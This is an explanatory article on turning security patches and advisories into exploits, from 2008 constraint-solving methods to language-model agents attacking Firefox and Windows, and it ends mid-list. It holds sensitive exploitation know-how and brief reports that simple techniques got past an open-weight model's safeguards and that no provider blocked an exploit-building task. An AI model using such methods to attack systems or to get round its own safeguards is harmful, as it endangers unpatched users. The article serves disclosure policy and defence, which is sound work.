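# Automatic exploit generation from patches and advisories, and what it means for publishing AI attack research

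## Vulnerabilities, patches, advisories and exploits

Automatic exploit generation from patches and advisories is the use of software to turn public information about a security flaw into an exploit, which is code that attacks the flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules. When the makers of a program learn of one, they usually release a patch, which changes the software to remove the flaw, and an advisory, which is a public notice of the flaw, its severity and the affected versions. Users need both to protect themselves. Attackers read them too, because many computers keep running the old version for weeks or months, and a good description of a flaw makes it much easier to exploit. For a long time, only skilled people could turn such a description into a working exploit. Researchers then wrote programs that did parts of the work, and since 2024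 they have used large language models for it. People who publish the attacks they find on AI models now face a similar problem.

### From discovery to advisory

A programmer writing a calendar program that opens invitation files might set aside memory for a 64-character event title and forget to make the program check that the title fits. When someone opens a file with a longer title, the extra characters overwrite whatever the program was keeping in neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

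Official definitions of a vulnerability cover much more than this sort of slip. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, defines a vulnerability in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems can qualify. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) use nearly the same wording. The program keeps the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number (its CVE) and a short description.

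Suppose a researcher opens a damaged invitation, sees the calendar crash and works out why. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. (CERT/CC avoids the term because it is hard to define.) The researcher writes to the maintainers in private. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, says an ideal report includes a description of the problem, an assessment of its impact and a minimal proof of concept (PoC), which is an input that triggers the vulnerability. Here the PoC is an invitation file with a very long title.

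The maintainers reproduce the crash, decide how urgent it is and write a patch. Here the patch is one line that makes the program reject any title over 64 characters. In CERT/CC's orderly version of the process, the researcher may test the patch before its release, and the two sides exchange draft advisories and agree on a date. On that date the maintainers release the patch and both sides publish their advisories. A CVE record follows, usually soon, and then an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds a severity score.

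Until then, everyone told of the vulnerability is under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. A longer embargo is not always safer. CISA and its partners point out that attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that each additional participant makes a leak more likely. Some researchers therefore set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix arrives in time, the team allows another 30 days for users to install it, according to Willis (2025).

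The maintainers could also include the new line in the next release without announcing it. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* advises against such silent fixes because far fewer people install them. Patching takes effort, and administrators often avoid it unless they're given a reason. Many also rely on scanning tools that look for known vulnerabilities by CVE number, so they can miss a fix that doesn't have one. In CERT/CC's view, an advisory must at least give enough detail to move people to act, or the disclosure has failed. The difficulty is that much of what persuades an administrator to patch is also useful to an attacker.

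### What an attacker learns from each document

The least detailed notices reveal almost nothing about a flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of such notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor received the report, which product is affected, and when the 90-day deadline expires. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Someone who read such a notice about the calendar program would know only that it had a flaw somewhere and would have to search the whole program to find it.

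An advisory narrows the search a good deal. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's advisories for Windows give the class of each bug, its severity and a set of questions and answers. The CVE Program requires every record to identify an affected product, state the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe it in prose and link to at least one public source. The record should also contain enough detail to distinguish the vulnerability from similar ones, which can mean naming the component or even the function at fault. An issuer may leave out the type of flaw only if it has been unable to determine it, not as a precaution. The record for the calendar program would show that all versions before the latest have a buffer overflow in the code that handles event titles, and an experienced attacker could guess the remaining details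 from that.

Having the patch reduces the guesswork. Patch diffing means comparing software before and after a patch to locate the flaw that was fixed. The calendar's source code is public, so the comparison takes a minute. The only difference is a line that checks the title against a limit of 64, and anyone who reads that line knows where the flaw was and what would trigger it.

The work is harder for commercial software, because the vendor publishes only machine code. *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security firm Errata Security, explains that it is still possible because vendors change as little as they can when they fix a bug, which makes the fix stand out. Build tools rearrange the program's layout between versions, but analysts have comparison software that ignores the rearrangement and finds changes in the logic. They still need some experience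 to sort the relevant changes from the rest.

A PoC write-up discloses the most. Its author explains how to trigger the flaw and often attaches the input that does so, in this case the invitation file. The reader then knows where the flaw is and how to trigger it, but may still lack a way to gain anything from it.

### From a crash to a campaign

The invitation file crashes the calendar program, which is annoying for the victim but of little use to a thief. A working exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden, such as running commands or reading protected files. To write one here, the attacker must control the contents of the overwritten memory precisely enough that the program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing, and must do so despite the protections in modern operating systems.

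Errata Security divided the work of turning a patch into an exploit into five steps. The analyst finds what the patch changed, works out which inputs make the changed code run, finds a way to get such an input to that code from outside the program, turns the fault into control of the machine, and adapts the result to the different versions that victims run. Errata Security found the third step the hardest, though it is trivial in the calendar program because the title comes straight from the file. The fourth was easy about half the time and could otherwise take several days. Depending on the flaw, a published crash may therefore leave an attacker with almost no work or with most of it still to do, and a reader can't always tell which from the write-up.

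Language models have had similarly uneven results in experiments. Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave several models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced a crash for 11 patches and a working exploit for only 2.

The field's vocabulary is loose enough to hide this difference. CERT/CC calls any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect an exploit, even if it only demonstrates that the vulnerability exists. The widely used severity standard CVSS once separated proof-of-concept code, which a skilled attacker might have to adjust heavily, from "functional" code, which works in most situations. Its current scale, reproduced in CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, has no separate grade for functional code and runs from "unreported" through "proof-of-concept" to "attacked". A headline about automatically generated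 exploits can therefore refer to crashes or to break-ins, and the reader has to check which.

An attack campaign needs more than a working exploit. The attacker also has to find targets (here, people who still run the old calendar), deliver the invitation and get them to open it, and evade security software. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these steps take time and resources, but argue that writing the exploit has historically been the worst bottleneck because few people had the expertise.

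CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out the rules for a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have used in practice. Neither security research nor a proof of concept (PoC) is enough for a listing. An attempted attack counts even if it fails, for instance because the target was a decoy. However, CISA warns that publishing a PoC can make attacks more likely.

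### The patch gap

Once the maintainers publish the fix, the calendar flaw stops being a zero-day and becomes an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but not yet patched everywhere. N-days exist because of the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users. CERT/CC distinguishes between a product and its instances. The maintainers have repaired the product, but every computer with the old version installed is a vulnerable instance until its owner updates it.

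The gap can open before users have anything to install. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code before they ship it to users. For the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days, which they consider fast for the industry. Willis describes another delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which one company has finished a fix but the companies that build its component into their own products have not yet adopted it. If a phone maker had copied the calendar's code into its own app, its customers would have to wait for the phone maker as well. Delays are longest for industrial control systems and medical devices, which often run on fixed maintenance schedules.

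Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known exploitation. The exposure window is the time when attackers have an exploit and users do not yet have the fix. Suppose the calendar's maintainers publish the patch and advisory on 1 March, an attacker finishes a working exploit on 6 March and first uses it on 9 March, and a small office installs the update on 21 March. The time to exploit is 8 days. The office's patch gap is 20 days, and its exposure window is the last 15 of them. Faster exploit writing lengthens the exposure window even if the office updates as quickly as before.

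### Full, coordinated and withheld disclosure

People who find vulnerabilities have argued for decades about how much to publish, and when. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with PoC code, and gives the vendor little or no warning. Supporters believe this lets users defend themselves and demand a fix, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first, and the two publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. They usually hold back PoC code and other technical details to slow attackers while users patch. Under withheld disclosure, those who know of the flaw tell nobody, or the vendor tells only its own customers, in the hope that attackers will never learn of it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that data on the results are hard to get because the cases stay hidden.

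CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* argues that coordination best balances the public's right to know about a flaw against the danger of publishing it before a fix exists. But where an attack could kill people, CERT/CC accepts that it may be prudent to withhold a report indefinitely, until few vulnerable systems remain, as long as no evidence emerges that attackers already know about the flaw.

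Withholding a flaw's details works less well once a patch is out, because anyone with the skill to read the patch can work them out. Errata Security recalls the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm, whose discoverers broke with the custom of the time and refused to release any details. The blog's author was then writing detection rules for a product that blocks network attacks, and couldn't write one for this flaw without knowing how it worked. The secrecy made extra work for the team, which had to compare the patch with the old version, build its own PoC and write the rule from that. Criminal groups used the same method, and by 2008 the author expected someone to have a working exploit within a day of any major patch.

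The need for that skill made partial disclosure worthwhile. A vendor could describe a flaw but withhold the code, expecting that most readers would be unable to write an exploit themselves. Vendors have less reason to expect that now. Xiao and colleagues report that their strongest model turned Windows patches into working exploits for about $2,000 each.

AI researchers have begun to publish descriptions of attacks as well. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it a little more narrowly, as an attack by a model's own user, through prompts, to get around restrictions on its outputs. Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it with permission, to find its failures, and NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* adds that testers often do this in a controlled environment and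 together with the developers. A red team that has found a jailbreak can announce only that it exists, describe the general method, or print the prompts in full. A jailbreak may not resemble a software flaw closely enough for the same rules to suit it. The CVE Program, for example, generally doesn't count a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. But researchers in both fields face much the same choice about how much to publish when a description is nearly enough to mount an attack.

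## Exploits built from patches

Analysts had been turning patches into exploits by hand for years when *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) presented a system for doing it automatically. The system used no machine learning. It extracted logical conditions from the patch and solved them, much like a set of equations. Language models have since taken over more of the work. By October 2026, a model that anyone can download had built attacks on six releases of Mozilla's Firefox browser, starting from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

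### Inputs that fail the new check

The task starts with a program P and its patched version P′. It also needs a safety policy φ, a rule that sorts the states of a running program into safe and unsafe. One such rule might be that a user's input must never overwrite the program's record of which instruction comes next. The goal is to find an input x for which

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

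The input x makes the old program, but not the new one, break the rule. Brumley and colleagues call any input that makes a program break the rule an exploit. They chose this definition because nobody knows in advance what the patched flaw allows. It might let an attacker read files, take over the machine or only crash the program.

The method relies on how programmers usually repair a common kind of flaw, in which a program accepts inputs that it can't handle safely. They add a check that rejects those inputs. An input that fails the check is therefore a good candidate for attacking the old program, which doesn't have it.

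Take the calendar program again. Suppose the old version accepts titles of any length L up to 255 characters, and the patch adds a check that L is at most 64. A useful input has to be one that the old program accepts and the new check rejects:

0 ≤ L ≤ 255 and not (L ≤ 64).

That leaves the 191 lengths from 65 to 255. The system passes these conditions to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying every condition or proves that none exist. If the solver returns 65, the system opens an invitation with a 65-character title in the old calendar while a monitor watches the memory. The monitor detects that the title has overrun the space reserved for it. The new calendar rejects the same file, so the input meets both halves of the definition.

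The system has to test each candidate on the old program because an input can fail the new check without being harmful. If the original programmer had reserved room for 80 characters, and the programmer who wrote the patch chose a limit of 64 out of caution, a 65-character title would fail the new check but not harm the old program. The system would discard it and try another candidate. It can also exclude an input that worked and look for a different one, which is how Brumley and colleagues produced three versions of one exploit.

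A person could solve the calendar case without a solver, but the main example in the paper is less obvious. A program takes a whole number, adds 2 if it is even and 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum that passes 4,294,967,295 starts again from zero, and the program reserves far too little memory. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this, so someone trying inputs at random would need over a billion attempts on average. The patch adds a check that the sum is larger than the input, and a solver can work backwards from that check to find one of the three.

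In a real program, the input must also reach the check. The calendar might read the title only in certain types of invitation, for instance, and only after a checksum matches. Each of these requirements becomes another condition for the solver. There are usually many routes through the code to the same check, so Brumley and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among them:

- They recorded the program as it handled an ordinary input, and kept only the conditions along that route. This gave the solver a small problem, but sometimes one with no solution.
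- They analysed the code without running it and covered every route from a chosen starting point. This missed less but could overwhelm the solver.
- They followed a recorded run part of the way and then covered every route from there to the check.

The analysis could succeed or fail depending on where it switched from following the recorded run to considering all routes through the code. For one flaw in Windows networking, switching slightly earlier in the code raised the number of routes from 496 to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory.

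### Five Microsoft programs

The system worked from Microsoft's machine code and used an existing tool to list the changes. The trial run eliminated changes that did not affect the program's behavior. Brumley and colleagues obtained an exploit, as they define the term, for each of the five programs they tried. The times below cover comparing the two versions and producing the input by the fastest method that worked.

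| Program | Flaw | What the exploit did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library used by Internet Explorer | Arithmetic that wraps round | Crashed the browser; took control after repeated launches | 378 seconds |
| Filter in Microsoft's web server | Incomplete filtering of folder names | Read files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Windows networking (IGMP) | Missing check on message options | Froze the machine | 186 seconds |
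| Windows graphics (GDI) | Arithmetic that wraps round | Crashed the program; took control after repeated launches | 119 seconds |
| Reader for PNG images | Buffer overflow | Crashed the program; took control after repeated launches | 131 seconds |

The researchers knew of no published exploits for the web server, networking or PNG flaws, so the system had done more than rediscover known attacks.

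The times make the system look somewhat faster than it is. They cover only the check that turned out to matter, because the researchers assumed an attacker could test the others in parallel on other machines. They also leave out the repeated launches needed to take control. The researchers supplied the ordinary inputs for the recorded runs, and they confirmed the web server and networking exploits by hand because their monitor couldn't detect those kinds of harm. None of the three ways of choosing routes worked on all five programs, although an attacker could try each in turn.

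A more serious limit is that the method only works if the patch adds a check. If the calendar's maintainers had made room for 255 characters instead of rejecting long titles, the system would have had nothing to solve. It also had trouble with patches that add several checks, where a harmful input may have to fail two at once. Brumley and colleagues did not claim that their techniques worked for all vulnerabilities. They argued that defenders should plan for capable attackers, and that five successes were enough to treat the threat as practical.

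The researchers worried most about how vendors sent out updates. Microsoft staggered its patches to avoid a flood of traffic, and an earlier study had found that 80% of the addresses using Windows Update took about 24 hours to check for a new patch. If an exploit takes minutes to produce, anyone who receives the patch early can attack people who have had no chance to install it. The researchers concluded that "those who have received a patch should be considered armed with an exploit".

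They suggested three remedies. A vendor could scramble the patched program so that the real change is hard to find, or distribute patches over a peer-to-peer network so that everyone gets them at about the same time. The third option was to send out the patch encrypted and release a short key once most machines had a copy. Everyone online could then install the fix at the same moment. But users would have to wait for a fix that was already on their computers, perhaps while a few attackers were exploiting the flaw.

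### Were they working exploits?

Errata Security replied in April 2008 that the paper was overstated. The firm objected that the researchers did not use "exploit" to mean a working exploit, and that their system automated only one step of the job.

The result holds up by the paper's own definition of an exploit, since all five inputs made the old programs do something unsafe. Errata Security was right to point out that this definition includes crashes, and that a reader who saw only the title would expect more. But it was less fair to the results. One exploit worked in the ordinary sense, letting an attacker read files that a web server is supposed to protect. Three others eventually gave control of the program. Only the networking exploit did nothing more than freeze the machine.

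The firm thought the system automated the step of finding inputs that make the changed code run, which it said rarely takes a person more than a couple of minutes. The objection is partly right about the harder task of getting such an input to the code from outside the program. When the flaw is in a library (a component that other programs use), the paper counts a set of values passed directly to one of the library's functions as an exploit. An attacker would still have to find a program that passes those values on. But several of the recorded runs began with something an outsider could send, such as a web request or a network message, and in those cases the solver's conditions covered the path from that input to the flawed code.

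Errata Security's best argument was that the system would save attackers little time, since skilled groups were already fast. Taking control of a machine and making the attack reliable still took an expert. The firm also doubted that scrambling patches would help, because it expected attackers to write tools that undid the scrambling. It noted that users already complained about late and buggy patches.

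### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the expert's work language models could do. They tested Anthropic's public models with their safeguards turned off, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, which it had released only to selected users. The results therefore show what the models could do, which is more than an ordinary customer could have got from them.

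The Firefox half of the study better tests how much a patch alone reveals. For each of the 18 patches to the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, a model received the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original bug report and the test Mozilla's programmers had written to make sure the bug stayed fixed, since such a test can show how to trigger it. The models had no internet access.

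Each model had three attempts at each of the 18 patches. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept (PoC) for 2 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview's first PoC took about 12 minutes, 13 were ready within 40 minutes of the start, and the last took about three hours.

Three attempts can make a model look more reliable than it is, so the researchers ran the three best models another 50 times on every patch. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 50 attempts for 7 of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one flaw each. An attacker may not care much about reliability, because one success is enough and further attempts cost only money.

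The researchers then gave the models a successful PoC and asked for a working exploit. To count, an exploit had to read a secret from a file that the JavaScript code should have been unable to reach, and it had to fail on the patched engine. Mythos Preview built eight, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the remaining models built none. Opus 4.8 had been close to Mythos Preview at producing crashes but was far behind at building exploits. Only Mythos Preview, the strongest model, often managed to take control of the program, which had been the expert's job.

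For Windows, the models had to work from machine code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ends. Each lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The models received the old and new machine code, a rough reconstruction of the old source code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's advisory. They could test their attempts on a live Windows machine.

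Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed the machine using 13 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 using 15 and Mythos Preview using 18. Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in 31 minutes and all 18 in six hours, for about $2,200 in total. Only Mythos Preview gained full control, with eight separate exploits that cost $15,700 in total. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It found ways to read and write the kernel's memory but couldn't combine them into a complete attack.

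Because the models had the advisories as well as the patches, the Windows results don't show how much each contributed.

The study also casts doubt on Microsoft's estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. These estimates appear in the company's advisories, and they matter because many administrators have more patches than they can install at once. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one of the flaws rated "Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratings are based on human attackers and may have to change. That seems right for flaws rated unlikely because exploiting them takes a lot of work. But 13 crashes are weaker evidence against the ratings than 13 working exploits, and attackers may leave a flaw unexploited because they have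 easier ways in.

Mythos Preview built exploits for fewer than half the patches in either set that Xiao and colleagues tested, and the eight for Firefox took 12 hours even with the attempts running in parallel. These results are a little weaker than the paper's conclusion that one person can now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. But 12 hours is still short compared with the time updates take to arrive. Under Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates in organisations, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices, and the service doesn't force a restart until day 11.

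### Epoch AI's attack on whole browsers

In June few people could have repeated the Mythos Preview results, because Anthropic controlled who used the model. That changed in August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 as an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) ranks it first among open-weight models for cyber capability, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

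The research group Epoch AI then tested what someone with limited resources could do with it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The aim was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking or downloading anything. Such a page could also steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

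Mozilla tries to limit what attackers can learn from fixes it hasn't yet shipped. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that the reports behind fixed security bugs stay closed until most users have updated. Mozilla also describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. It told the model to look for fixes that the release didn't yet contain, and gave it no further help. The model itself picked out the changes that mattered for security and chose which flaws to use.

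It succeeded against all six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model refused or blocked the work. Ament and colleagues had presented the task as a security exercise, but say their activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack once everything is in place. In total, the team spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would face some of those costs, but probably not all, since an attacker doesn't need to keep the experiment fair or safe.

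It is harder to say how much of the success came from the patches. A modern browser runs the code from web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. Someone who takes over that process still can't read the user's files. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that, according to Mozilla, a full attack needs at least two flaws, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an escape flaw is likewise useless without one that gives control inside the sandbox. Xiao and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing the JavaScript engine on its own. In still earlier work by Anthropic, Claude's exploits for Firefox ran only because the researchers had removed the sandbox.

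GLM 5.3 got past the protections, but in the most recent versions it used an unpublished flaw to do so. The fixes in Mozilla's code helped it gain limited control of the browser, and the unpublished flaw let it reach the files, so these attacks combined an N-day with a zero-day. Their success rate and price therefore reflect the model's ability to find new vulnerabilities as well as read patches. With the same patches but no such flaw to find, it might not have got past the sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and Epoch AI expects this to make similar attacks harder.

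The patches still helped a good deal, because an attacker who gets one flaw from a published fix has only the other left to find. According to Cornelißen, GLM 5.3 found the missing flaw again in every attempt, so another attacker using the same model would probably have found it too. Ament and colleagues mention the unpublished flaw only in connection with the most recent versions, so published fixes may have been enough for some of the earlier ones. Antipov reports that Mozilla plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defences at different times, so that attackers can't collect a full set of flaws from the public code.

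The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They suggest Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model had already built five working attacks in laboratory tests on major platforms, including Chrome. This shows that a model can break into Chrome, but not that it can do so starting from a patch.

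### What the machines did in 2008 and in 2026

Brumley and colleagues automated the search for an input that triggers a flaw. An existing tool had already found the changes made by the patch, and the researchers supplied the starting inputs. When a crash could lead to control of the program, their system could select which part of memory to overwrite. However, it had to repeat the attack until memory happened to have the layout the exploit needed.

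Mythos Preview was also given the changes. It worked out how to reach the flaw, triggered it, and bypassed the protections that operating systems have gained since 2008. GLM 5.3 started at an earlier step, with a large body of public code in which nobody had marked the security fixes, and produced a web page that attacked its visitors. People still had to build the environment GLM 5.3 worked in.

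The newer systems also handle more kinds of patches than the 2008 method, which depended on the patch adding a check. A language model can read a patch roughly as a programmer would and try to infer why someone enlarged a buffer or reordered two operations.

Language models are slower and less predictable than constraint solvers. The 2008 system took under seven minutes for each of its five programs, while Mythos Preview's fastest Firefox PoC took 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the programs and computers were so different. Any input a constraint solver finds is certain to fail the check added by the patch, and if the solver reports that there is none, no input along the code paths it covered will fail that check. A failed attempt by a language model shows very little, since the same model may succeed on the next try.

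Closed models have continued to improve since Xiao and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released to selected customers in November 2026, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 exploits that give an ordinary user greater privileges. That is far more exploits than any team of experts would write by hand. These figures cover known flaws in general, not only those learned from patches.

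There are also more patches to work from, partly because defenders use AI too. Antipov reports that since February 2026, the Firefox team has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search for bugs and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has already seen signs that GLM 5.3 can use some of these fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models found.

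## Exploits built from advisories and vulnerability reports

An advisory or CVE record describes a flaw in words, without the exact code changes that a patch contains. For a long time, programs could do little with these descriptions. In 2017 researchers built a system that extracted useful details from them, and since 2024 language models have read them directly. By August 2026 an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and work through many steps) could exploit a flaw given only its type and which code to look at.

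### A fuzzer that reads bug reports

Brumley and colleagues' method worked only on patches that add a check. *SemFuzz* (You, Zong and colleagues, 2017) estimated that such patches fix only about 5% of Linux kernel vulnerabilities. Other patches often replace a whole block of code.

To handle these other repairs, SemFuzz uses the text that accompanies a patch. The system, also called SemFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes or other abnormal behaviour. An ordinary fuzzer gets little guidance on where to look. SemFuzz starts with the CVE description and the note that Linux developers attach to each fix, and extracts the affected version, the type of flaw, the functions involved, the variables that matter and the system calls (the requests programs make to the kernel).

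SemFuzz predates large language models, so it had to analyse the grammar of each sentence to work out what a word meant. "Read", for example, is part of the name of an error in "buffer over-read" but names a system call in "a read system call". The analysis sometimes failed, as when SemFuzz mistook "connecting a device" in one record for the system call that opens a network connection. About 84% of the system calls it extracted were right, and it always got the version and the type of flaw right.

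SemFuzz then starts a copy of the affected kernel and builds a first sequence of system calls from what it has extracted. The order matters, because some flaws appear only after a program has made another call first. SemFuzz keeps altering the sequence and prefers versions that get closer to the code that the patch changed. Within a function, it scores each one as

score = 100 × a / (a + b − 1),

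where a is the number of blocks of code from the start of the function to the point reached, and b is the number from there to the patched block, counting the blocks at both ends. If the patched block is the 100th and a sequence gets to the 95th, then a is 95, b is 6 and the score is 95. SemFuzz would work on that sequence before one that gets only to the 90th block. It also monitors the variables it found in the text, and favours the kinds of change that affect them.

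Wei You and colleagues tested SemFuzz on 112 Linux kernel flaws, with up to 48 hours for each. It triggered 18 of them (16%), taking 13.2 hours on average. In another 46 cases, it reached the vulnerable function but couldn't trigger the flaw. The researchers call the 18 results exploits, but they count a crash as enough, so these are proofs of concept. They found published exploits for only 5 of the 18, and SemFuzz had reached those flaws through different sequences of calls than the published exploits used.

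To see how much the extra information helped, the researchers ran Syzkaller, a leading fuzzer for the Linux kernel, on the same 18 flaws. They specified which part of the kernel to test but gave it none of the reports. It triggered 7 of them, taking 33.9 hours on average. The difference can't be attributed to the text alone, because SemFuzz also used the patch to identify the functions involved and to measure its progress.

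SemFuzz also found two flaws besides the ones it was targeting. One was a zero-day close to a known flaw. The other resembled a known flaw in a related part of the kernel, and the developers had already fixed it, though the researchers found no public report of it. A description of one flaw can therefore lead an attacker to others.

Wei You and colleagues suggested two ways to make CVE records less useful to automatic exploit generators. A record could name the system calls but omit the values that trigger the flaw, or it could mention extra functions and variables to mislead an automated attacker. They thought the records might still serve their purpose of identifying and cataloguing flaws just as well. That seems optimistic, because Errata Security's team needed technical details to write a detection rule for the Blaster flaw, and false details would have delayed them even more than missing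 ones.

### GPT-4 with and without the description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) had a language model do the whole job. They built an agent from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and gave it a web browser, web search, a terminal and a way to write and run code. The program connecting these parts was only 91 lines long. They tested the agent on 15 known flaws in open-source software, most of it for websites.

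With a description of the flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%, the paper's headline result) at least once in five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. Without the description, it exploited only one (7%). GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none even with the description, so the researchers tested only GPT-4 without it. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also failed, but the comparison is weak because the scanners can't carry out attacks by themselves and several of the flaws were in software they don't cover.

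Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, but another of their measurements complicates this. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in five cases, a third of the total, but could exploit only one of them. The description apparently helped even when the agent could identify the flaw without it. One reason may be that the agent, when it had to guess, tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others.

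The 87% would be less impressive if the agent copied exploits that other people had already published. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ends, and the agent exploited nine of those. It can't have remembered exploits for those nine from training, but it could search the web. Fang and colleagues note that many disclosures lack step-by-step instructions, but they don't say how many of their 15 flaws had exploits online.

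The flaws were also fairly easy to exploit. Five were cross-site scripting, a common error that lets an attacker plant code in a page that other people will open. None required the careful control of memory used in the later Firefox and Windows exploits. The researchers had to leave out commercial software and anything they couldn't get running, which probably removed some harder cases. When they estimated costs, they assumed a human expert would need only half an hour per exploit, which also suggests the flaws were easy. They put the expert's cost at $25, compared with $8.80 per successful exploit for the agent.

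OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the agent's prompt, and they agreed to provide it only on request. They published the list of tools and a general description of the agent's design. The agent required so little code that a competent programmer could probably have built something similar from the paper.

### Reproducing 428 vulnerabilities

A much larger experiment, *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2026), addresses most of these objections. The researchers collected all 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025 whose source code they could get. The CVEs were newer than the training data of the models that attacked them, and the researchers recorded which ones already had a public PoC. According to the paper, similar studies with language models had typically used 15 to 40 hand-picked CVEs, and some teams had spent over 720 hours preparing them.

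Ullah and colleagues' system reproduced 428 of the 841 CVEs (51%), at an average of $2.77 each. The successes covered 267 projects, 141 types of flaw and 22 programming languages. They built it to produce test cases for security research, which are slow to make by hand. An earlier effort to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux took 43 people and over 3,600 hours.

Most of CVE-Genie's work goes into preparing a vulnerable copy of the software and checking the result. The system divides it among several agents in four groups:

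- The *Processor* downloads a vulnerable version of the software and collects the CVE description, the patch and any advisories. A small model condenses them into notes for the other agents. If the advisories contain no exploit, it adds an outline of what one might involve.
- The *Builder* installs the software. One agent reads the project's files and makes a plan, another follows the plan, and a critic checks the outcome.
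- The *Exploiter* has an agent that writes an attack and runs it, and a critic that looks for mistakes and shortcuts.
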